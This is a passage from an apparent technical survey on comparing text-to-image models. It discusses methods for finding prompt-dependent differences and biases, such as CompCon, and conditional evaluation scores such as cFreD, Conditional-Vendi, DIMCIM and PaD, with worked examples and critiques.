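The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) compares two newer ones, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they were in January 2026. Each model generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four phrases, and face-analysis software classified the people in them as men or women.

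| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 85.7 points |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 81.8 points |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 62.7 points |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 27.0 points |

The four phrases mean nearly the same thing, and most people would put them in one prompt category. Yet the gap between the models is three times as large for "a human being" as for "someone". The study shows that large prompt-dependent differences persist in newer models, but it doesn't show that CompCon would find them, because Balestri chose gender as an attribute in advance.

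Such habits can also survive further training. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, used them to identify which model a modified version came from. Their prompts left the subject open but combined unusual conditions, such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal", because further training tends to overwrite a model's response to common prompts. CLIP then classified which animal appeared. Using 42 prompts with 30 images each, they matched all 13 modified models to the correct family out of six.

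### How far to trust the descriptions

CompCon uses CLIP to detect whether an image shows an attribute, so CLIP's errors affect both stages. Dunlap attributes a significant share of CompCon's failures to these errors. In one example, CLIP detected more formal attire in PixArt-α's image when both images showed it. In another, it detected glowing red eyes when neither image showed them. The search could make the problem worse, since it favours prompts with z = 1, including those on which CLIP is wrong.

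To check for false alarms, Dunlap tested random attributes unrelated to the images. They scored at most 1%, while real ones scored 15%. This suggests that irrelevant attributes rarely cause false alarms, but plausible ones still can, because z counts differences in only one direction. Suppose two identical models draw a man half the time, and CLIP never makes a mistake. In a quarter of image pairs, the first image will show a man and the second won't. With three pairs per prompt, this will happen in at least two pairs for about 16% of prompts, so "a man" would score 16% even though the models don't differ. Running the comparison in both directions would reveal the false alarm, because the score would be about the same each way.

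The same rule can miss a difference that appears in a minority of images. If one model adds flames to 30% of its pictures of angry people and the other never does, at least two of three pairs differ in this way for only 22% of prompts about angry people.

CompCon also depends on the models that propose and describe the differences. Dunlap acknowledges that their biases can make it miss some differences, but argues that the descriptions still agree with what people find. The human checks support this for the planted differences, but not for the findings on real models. Random errors matter less than these biases. When GPT-4o had to propose attributes without seeing the images in 25% of cases, the top-1 attribute score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, because CLIP can rank the right attribute highly even if it is proposed only once.

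Results suffer more when the supporting models are weaker. With small open models in place of GPT-4o for both tasks, the attribute scores were 0.39 and 0.43. Dunlap describes this version as still better than the alternatives, but its scores were lower than VisDiff's 0.47 and 0.62. Even strong general-purpose models can fail on specialised images. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of sets of chest X-rays, and its top answer scored 2%. Replacing the captioning model and CLIP with medical versions raised this to 29%, and further changes, including repeated rounds of proposals, raised it to 47%.

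For the real comparisons, Dunlap set t and δ by hand after looking at which prompts counted as different, and lists the values for each attribute. Readers can therefore inspect these choices, but the 52% for wet streets and the 76% for mandalas may rest on different standards for what counts as a difference. Anyone repeating the method could choose the thresholds on one set of prompts and report results on another.

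Planted differences may be easier to find than natural ones. In ID², the altered prompt asks for the attribute, most of the images show it, and only one difference is planted at a time. Real models can differ in many ways at once, and each difference may be only a tendency. The 200 unrelated prompts make the test harder, but they don't weaken the difference on the prompts where it occurs. Some of the planted pairs are odd, such as vines in pictures of technology, so a language model would struggle to guess them from the prompts alone.

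Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on weaker differences by swapping 30% of the images between the two sets, and the score for its top answer on the hardest cases fell from 63% to 49%. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, point out that swapping produces only one kind of weak difference, in which a trait is common in one set and less common in the other. A new fashion for pink cars would instead produce a trait that is absent from older photographs and still rare in recent ones, so they built a separate test for such cases.

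Even when the models do differ, the description of the prompts may name the wrong trigger. CompCon found that PixArt-α gave objects a menacing appearance when prompts assigned them feelings. But most of the prompts it had written were also alliterative, like "nervous notebook" and "terrified teapot", which the description didn't mention. GPT-4o receives earlier prompts when it writes new ones, so it can copy a feature that the description leaves out. A person could test the description by writing new prompts from it alone. Dunlap also got vague descriptions when the starting prompts were short and abstract, and more specific descriptions when they came from a list of professions.

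*CCDiff*, a newer method by Bisht, Li and colleagues, depends less on language models. It starts from a pool of candidate concepts and uses a statistical technique to find those that distinguish two groups of images. On VisDiff's test set, it matched or beat earlier methods and ran more than twice as fast. Like VisDiff, it compares whole sets of images, so it would have to run separately on each kind of prompt to find the prompt-dependent differences that CompCon looks for.

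### Searching one model at a time

Other methods look for weaknesses or biases in a single model. OpenBias has a language model suggest possible biases from a list of captions, then asks a vision-language model whether they appear. Dunlap ran it on CompCon's prompts and found biases in age and gender, but not the flames, the wet streets or the women with glasses. Comparing two models makes such tendencies easier to notice because nobody has to think of them in advance, but it misses any that both models share.

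*FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a search for combinations of objects and attributes that a model fails to generate as prompted. The search found 247,430 failing combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo, the newer model, has more only because the search could go further before the model failed. Its failure rate was lower, at 42% compared with 56% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares a generated image with a real one for the same caption, using a network that breaks both down into a shared list of visual concepts. The same method could be used to compare two models.

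Small changes in wording can have large effects, as in the "corporate" and "beautiful" surgeon examples. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic way to find such wordings. A language model writes a prompt word by word, and a classifier inside the image model steers the language model towards words that make one gender or race more likely. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The search also found prompts that produced up to 76% men in models that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender bias. The search needs access to the image model's internal activations, which commercial services don't usually provide.

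*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) requires only the generated images. For each prompt, a language model writes 15 variations that spell out different readings, such as a male nurse or a nurse outdoors. CLIP then measures how well 15 images from the image model cover these variations. The search keeps the prompts with the poorest coverage, alters them and repeats the process. For "a photo of a nurse", all three image models tested generated mostly women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 also made most of its images black and white, and FLUX.1 Schnell often added masks.

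Cohen and colleagues also tested each of four models on the prompts found for the other three. Every model scored worst on the prompts found for it, although the other models also did poorly on them. Someone comparing two models could similarly search for problem prompts with each model separately, run both models on both lists, and look for prompts where only one has the problem.

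## Scores that take the prompt into account

Category breakdowns, disagreement modes and verbal descriptions all give several results, which is inconvenient for ranking many models. A single score is easier to use, and several exist that keep each image paired with its prompt. They detect differences that FID misses, but most of them measure how far a model is from some ideal, so two models can get the same score while falling short in different ways.

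### The conditional Fréchet distance

FID compares one pool of generated images with one pool of real ones. The conditional Fréchet distance makes the same comparison for each prompt separately and then averages the results. With r for real images, g for generated images and t for the prompt, the formula is:

average over all prompts t of [ ‖μ_r|t − μ_g|t‖² + Tr( Σ_r|t + Σ_g|t − 2(Σ_r|t Σ_g|t)^½ ) ]

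In 2019, DeVries and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Joint Distance, which attaches the prompt's embedding to the image's embedding and computes the ordinary Fréchet distance on the combined vectors. Soloveitchik and colleagues later proposed a conditional version, cFID, for models that turn one image into another. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025), Koo, Hernandez and colleagues applied the conditional version to text prompts, replaced Inception with DINOv2, and called the resulting score cFreD.

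Most test sets have only one real image per prompt, and nobody can compute a covariance from one image. cFreD therefore uses all the prompts together. It finds the best linear prediction of the image embedding y from the prompt embedding x, and treats the prediction as the mean for that prompt. The covariance of whatever the prediction leaves unexplained,

Σ_y|x = Σ_yy − Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy,

then serves for every prompt alike. This shortcut can hide a difference in variety. Suppose one model draws doctors against many backgrounds and nurses always against the same one, while another model does the reverse. If the average background is the same throughout, cFreD puts the two models at distance zero, although they differ on both prompts.

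### Two models on opposite sides of the reference

In the doctor and nurse example, model A draws only male doctors and female nurses, model B does the opposite, and the reference set has equal numbers of men and women in each job. If men count as +1 and women as −1, the reference doctors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A's doctors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so their squared distance from the reference is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2. Model B's doctors have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0, so their squared distance is also 2. For nurses, the two models' means swap signs, and both squared distances are still 2.

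The table shows the results for plain headshots that don't indicate the job. For the joint distance, the prompt counts as one more number, +1 for "a doctor" and −1 for "a nurse".

| | A from reference | B from reference | A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint distance | 1.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Conditional distance | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both prompt-aware distances show that the two models are one-sided, which FID cannot do for these images. The models still get equal scores, because two very different models can be equally far from the reference even when the distance takes the prompt into account.

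One can solve this part of the problem by replacing the real images with model B's and computing the conditional distance between the two models. Every prompt then contributes zero or more to the average, so a difference on doctors can't cancel a difference on nurses. The differences can cancel when each model is compared with a reference, because one model may be closer to it on doctors and further away on nurses. The average still doesn't show which prompts contributed most, and a large difference on a rare kind of prompt adds little to it.

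### Agreement with human preference

Koo and colleagues tested how well cFreD ranks models compared with people. These are the percentages of pairs of models that each score put in the same order as human preferences:

| Test | cFreD | FID | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, nine models and real photographs | 91.1% | 86.7% | 15.6% |
| PartiPrompts, four models | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| COCO captions, nine newer models | 66.7% | 41.7% | 47.2% |

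The reported squared correlations between cFreD and human preference are 0.97, 0.73 and 0.33. Squaring removes the sign, so a high value doesn't show that a metric agrees with people. CLIP-Score's squared correlation on HPDv2 is 0.63, although it ranked the models in almost the reverse of the human order.

The first two tests favor any score that measures distance from a reference, because Koo and colleagues used the image that people liked best for each prompt as the reference. A popular model therefore supplied many of the reference images and was bound to be close to them. In the COCO test, where the reference images were real photographs, cFreD ordered 24 of 36 pairs correctly, compared with 15 for FID and 29 for each of three scores trained on human preferences. A random ranking would order at least 24 pairs correctly about 13% of the time.

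In the COCO test, adding the prompt to the Fréchet distance did not separate Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Both had a cFreD of 9.49. Their FIDs were 10.27 and 10.46, and their CLIP-Scores were 31.74 and 31.68. But their ratings on a public leaderboard were 1069 and 944, which on the usual Elo scale means that voters would prefer the larger model about 67% of the time.

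Combining the older scores didn't help either. Koo and colleagues tuned a weighted sum of FID and CLIP-Score on the COCO test, where it ordered 60% of the pairs correctly. On HPDv2, the same sum ordered 30% correctly, compared with 86.7% for FID alone.

### Counting distinct images for similar prompts

The Vendi Score is a starting point for measuring how much a model varies what a prompt leaves open. It estimates how many distinct images a set contains. If K_X is the matrix of similarities between n images, the score is exp(H(K_X/n)), where H is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues. Ten equally large groups of identical images, with no similarity between groups, would score 10. But the score ignores the prompts, so varied prompts alone can raise it.

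Conditional-Vendi, by Jalali and colleagues, subtracts the entropy of the prompts:

Conditional-Vendi = exp( H(K_X ∘ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n) )

K_T contains the similarities between prompts, and K_X ∘ K_T is the entry-by-entry product that PromptSplit also uses. The ordinary Vendi Score equals Conditional-Vendi times Information-Vendi, which measures how strongly the images depend on the prompts.

For the headshots of doctors and nurses, if the kernel treats men and women as unrelated and the two prompts as unrelated, the Vendi Score is 2 for both models and for the reference set. Conditional-Vendi is 2 for the reference set but 1 for each model, because each model always shows a given job with the same sex. The lower score reflects the lack of variety within each prompt, but it is the same for both models even though they pair jobs and sexes in opposite ways.

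Jalali and colleagues tested Conditional-Vendi on Stable Diffusion XL pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. The score rose with the number of kinds when the prompts specified only "an animal", but hardly rose when they specified the kind of animal, because the variety then came from the prompts. The ordinary Vendi Score rose in both cases.

The variety of a model's images can differ greatly between subjects. PixArt-α had a Conditional-Vendi score of 82.81 on prompts about dogs and 21.29 on prompts about airplanes. For unrelated groups of prompts, the overall score is the geometric mean of the groups' scores, which would be about 42 for an even mix of these two. A model with varied airplanes and repetitive dogs could also score 42, so breaking the score down by category is as necessary for Conditional-Vendi as it is for CLIP-Score.

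It also needs many images. The full version had not stabilized at 25,000. Jalali and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only the largest eigenvalues or using a related score, Conditional-RKE, which replaces the entropy with a simpler formula. Both alternatives stabilized before 15,000 images.

Like cFreD, *Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024) removes the part of each image embedding that a linear function of the prompt can predict. It then measures the variety in what remains. In a test on computer-drawn scenes with one, two or three shapes, the score rose from 2.53 to 3.70 as the number of shapes increased when the prompts didn't mention shapes, but stayed between 2.94 and 2.96 when the prompts named them.

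Scendi can't detect how evenly a model mixes men and women in the doctor and nurse example. If there are only two different headshots, the remainder can vary in only one direction, so the score is 1 even for a model that draws men and women equally often. But when Ospanov and colleagues tested Scendi on pictures of doctors, the score rose as sexes and ages became more evenly mixed, presumably because real portraits also vary in many other ways.

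### What a model draws by default and on request

A model that always draws white refrigerators may be unable to draw others, or it may just need to be asked. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) separate the two cases in *DIMCIM*, presented at the ICCV conference. Each of their general prompts, such as "The dog plays in the grass", has specific versions that add one attribute, such as "The brown dog plays in the grass". A vision-language model then estimates how clearly each attribute appears in the images. For a prompt p and an attribute a,

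S(p, a) = average score for a − average score for the other attributes of the same type.

The two summary scores are:

- Does-It = 1 − average of |S(p, a)| over general prompts, which is high when no attribute dominates by default;
- Can-It = average of S(p, a) over specific prompts that request a, which is high when the model draws what the prompt requests.

The benchmark covers 30 everyday objects and animals, with 494 attributes and 14,641 specific prompts. Teotia and colleagues left out people.

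| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (an internal Meta model) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues see a trade-off in which larger models follow requests for attributes better but vary those attributes less when the prompt doesn't request them. Stronger guidance had the same effect on Flow-Int. Part of this trade-off may come from the formula. If a model draws attributes less distinctly, all its values of S shrink towards zero, which raises Does-It and lowers Can-It even if its defaults are just as one-sided. Shrinking the values for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by 8% would give it the same Does-It score as Stable Diffusion 2.1 and close about 40% of the gap in Can-It between the two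 models.

The scores for single attributes are more useful for comparing two models. If one model drew only white refrigerators and another only black ones, both would get the same Does-It score for colour, because their values of S differ only in sign and the formula drops the sign. The detailed results also include failures that can't be inferred from either summary. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't specify the wings' position, but had trouble drawing closed wings when the prompt asked for them. FLUX.1-dev had trouble putting a boat on land, which other models could do.

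A model's defaults seem to come largely from its training images. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a public collection of 12 million captioned images and scored the attributes in both the collection and the model's output. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in the training images but rare in the output.

### Asking people about one attribute

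Automatic diversity scores are only useful if they measure something people recognise as diversity, and people need to know which kind of diversity to look for. In a pilot study for *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, raters saw two sets of four images and chose the more diverse set or called them equal. The researchers had built the sets to have a known right answer. Raters were right 30.0% of the time when the question mentioned only diversity, about what guessing would give. When the question named an attribute, such as the colour of the apples, they were right 82.5% of the time. When the sets had eight images each and raters also had to count the different colours before answering, they were right 77.9% of the time.

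The main study used 86 subject-attribute pairs and, together with the pilot, collected 24,591 ratings. Google's Imagen 3 and Black Forest Labs' Flux 1.1 performed best of the five models, and neither did significantly worse than any other. The Vendi Score matched the raters' judgments on about 65% of the pairs of image sets that they didn't call equal, and on about 80% when the raters' counts differed by more than four.

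Naming the attribute prevents variety in the background from making up for a lack of variety in the subject. But counting the attribute's distinct values doesn't show which values appear or how often. A set of eight red apples and a set of eight green apples each count as one colour, and a set of seven red apples and one green apple gets the same count as a set with four of each.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes TPIPS, a vision-language model that rates how similar two images are in a named respect, such as pose or lighting. Its training data contains 260,000 examples, each with three images and an aspect on which to compare them. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) feed these similarities into the Vendi Score and rescale the result to run from 0 (all images alike in the named respect) to 1. They tested the score on requests from people who had looked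 at a model's images and written what they wanted to vary.

| | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt (VQAScore) | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| Variety by default | 0.124 | 0.202 |
| Variety after T-DIG rewrites the prompts | 0.379 | 0.346 |

By default, Qwen-Image's images matched the prompts more closely than the other model's but were less varied. T-DIG uses a language model to write a different, more specific prompt for each image, and with these prompts Qwen-Image's images became the more varied. Which model produces more varied images can therefore depend on whether the user's prompts specify how the images should differ.

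### Measuring how strongly an attribute appears

Attribute-level scores compare how often, or how clearly, particular attributes appear in two sets of images. To get round CLIP-Score's narrow range of values, Kim and colleagues measured images and texts from their own averages. Their Heterogeneous CLIPScore for an image x and an attribute a is

100 · cos( v(x) − average image embedding, c(a) − average attribute embedding ),

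where v and c are CLIP's image and text embeddings. The average image comes from the reference set and the average attribute from the list under study.

Single-attribute Divergence (SaD) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of these scores in the generated and reference images, one attribute at a time. Paired-attribute Divergence (PaD) does the same for pairs of attributes. Both are lower when the generated images are closer to the reference.

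A test with celebrity photographs closely resembles the doctor and nurse example. Three sets of images had the same numbers of men, women and people with glasses, but only men wore glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C. Average SaD was 1.52 between A and B and 1.51 between A and C, so it did not reflect the reversal. PaD for men and glasses rose from 5.68 between A and B to 251.34 between A and C.

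PaD also exposed a fault behind a good FID. ProjectedGAN, a face generator, had an FID of 5.45, better than three of the seven other models in the comparison, but the worst SaD and PaD of all. Some of its babies had beards. Among text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had about twice the SaD of version 1.5 on COCO captions, although others had reported a better FID for it. Kim and colleagues concluded that both versions tend to leave out plates and groups of people. (Their formula for the direction of a difference has the opposite sign from their explanation of it, so that conclusion is worth checking.)

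### Prompts with "without" in them

Heterogeneous CLIPScore depends on which attributes are on the list. With only two, the average lies exactly halfway between them, so an image's score for one is always minus its score for the other. No image could then score high for both a smile and glasses. RA-CLIPScore, which Lu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2026, avoids this by treating each attribute as a separate yes-or-no question:

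1. Write two sentences for the attribute, such as "This is a photo of eyeglasses" and "This is a photo without eyeglasses".
2. Compare both sentences with the whole image and with each small patch of it, and turn each pair of similarities into a probability that the attribute is present.
3. Adjust each patch's probability using the links CLIP has found between patches.
4. Combine the results, giving more weight to the parts most similar to the first sentence.

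CLIP's last layer removes much of the location information from the patch vectors. RA-CLIPScore, introduced by Lu and colleagues, skips that layer's mixing step for the patches, so each vector still describes its own part of the picture. This helps most with small details. For five local attributes of faces, RA-CLIPScore separated images with and without the attribute by 2.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for Heterogeneous CLIPScore and 1.47 for CLIP-Score. But as a classifier of faces, it was right only slightly more often than CLIP-Score, 79.75% of the time compared with 79.44%.

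Lu and colleagues repeated the glasses test with their own sets. When the wearers' sex was reversed, PaD rose from 2.80 to 79.00, but SaD for glasses also rose, from 4.52 to 693.97. They take this as a sign of sensitivity. But if the share of people with glasses was the same in every set, as in Kim's test, SaD should have stayed the same, and its rise would mean that the score for glasses depends on who wears them.

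The patches can also be used to compare where things appear. For each patch, Lu and colleagues subtract the average score in the generated images from the average in the real ones. On ImageNet classes, the average size of this difference was nearly the same for StyleGAN-XL (0.0136) and a latent diffusion model (0.0146). But StyleGAN-XL differed most from the photographs on rotary telephones, carousels and iPods, and the diffusion model on burritos, chain-link fences and cartons. BigGAN did worse than both, at 0.0232, and almost always drew electric guitars at an angle of about 45 degrees.

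SaD and PaD still pool the images from all prompts. PaD can detect that model A's doctors are men if the clothing shows the job, but not from plain headshots. Lu and colleagues mostly tested generators that take no text, for which pooling doesn't matter. Comparing two text-to-image models would require computing the divergence between their images separately for each prompt category, with one model's images as the reference. Sample size limits how finely the prompts can be divided, because Kim and colleagues found that their version became stable only above 50,000 images. The comparison would also miss any attribute that isn't on the list.
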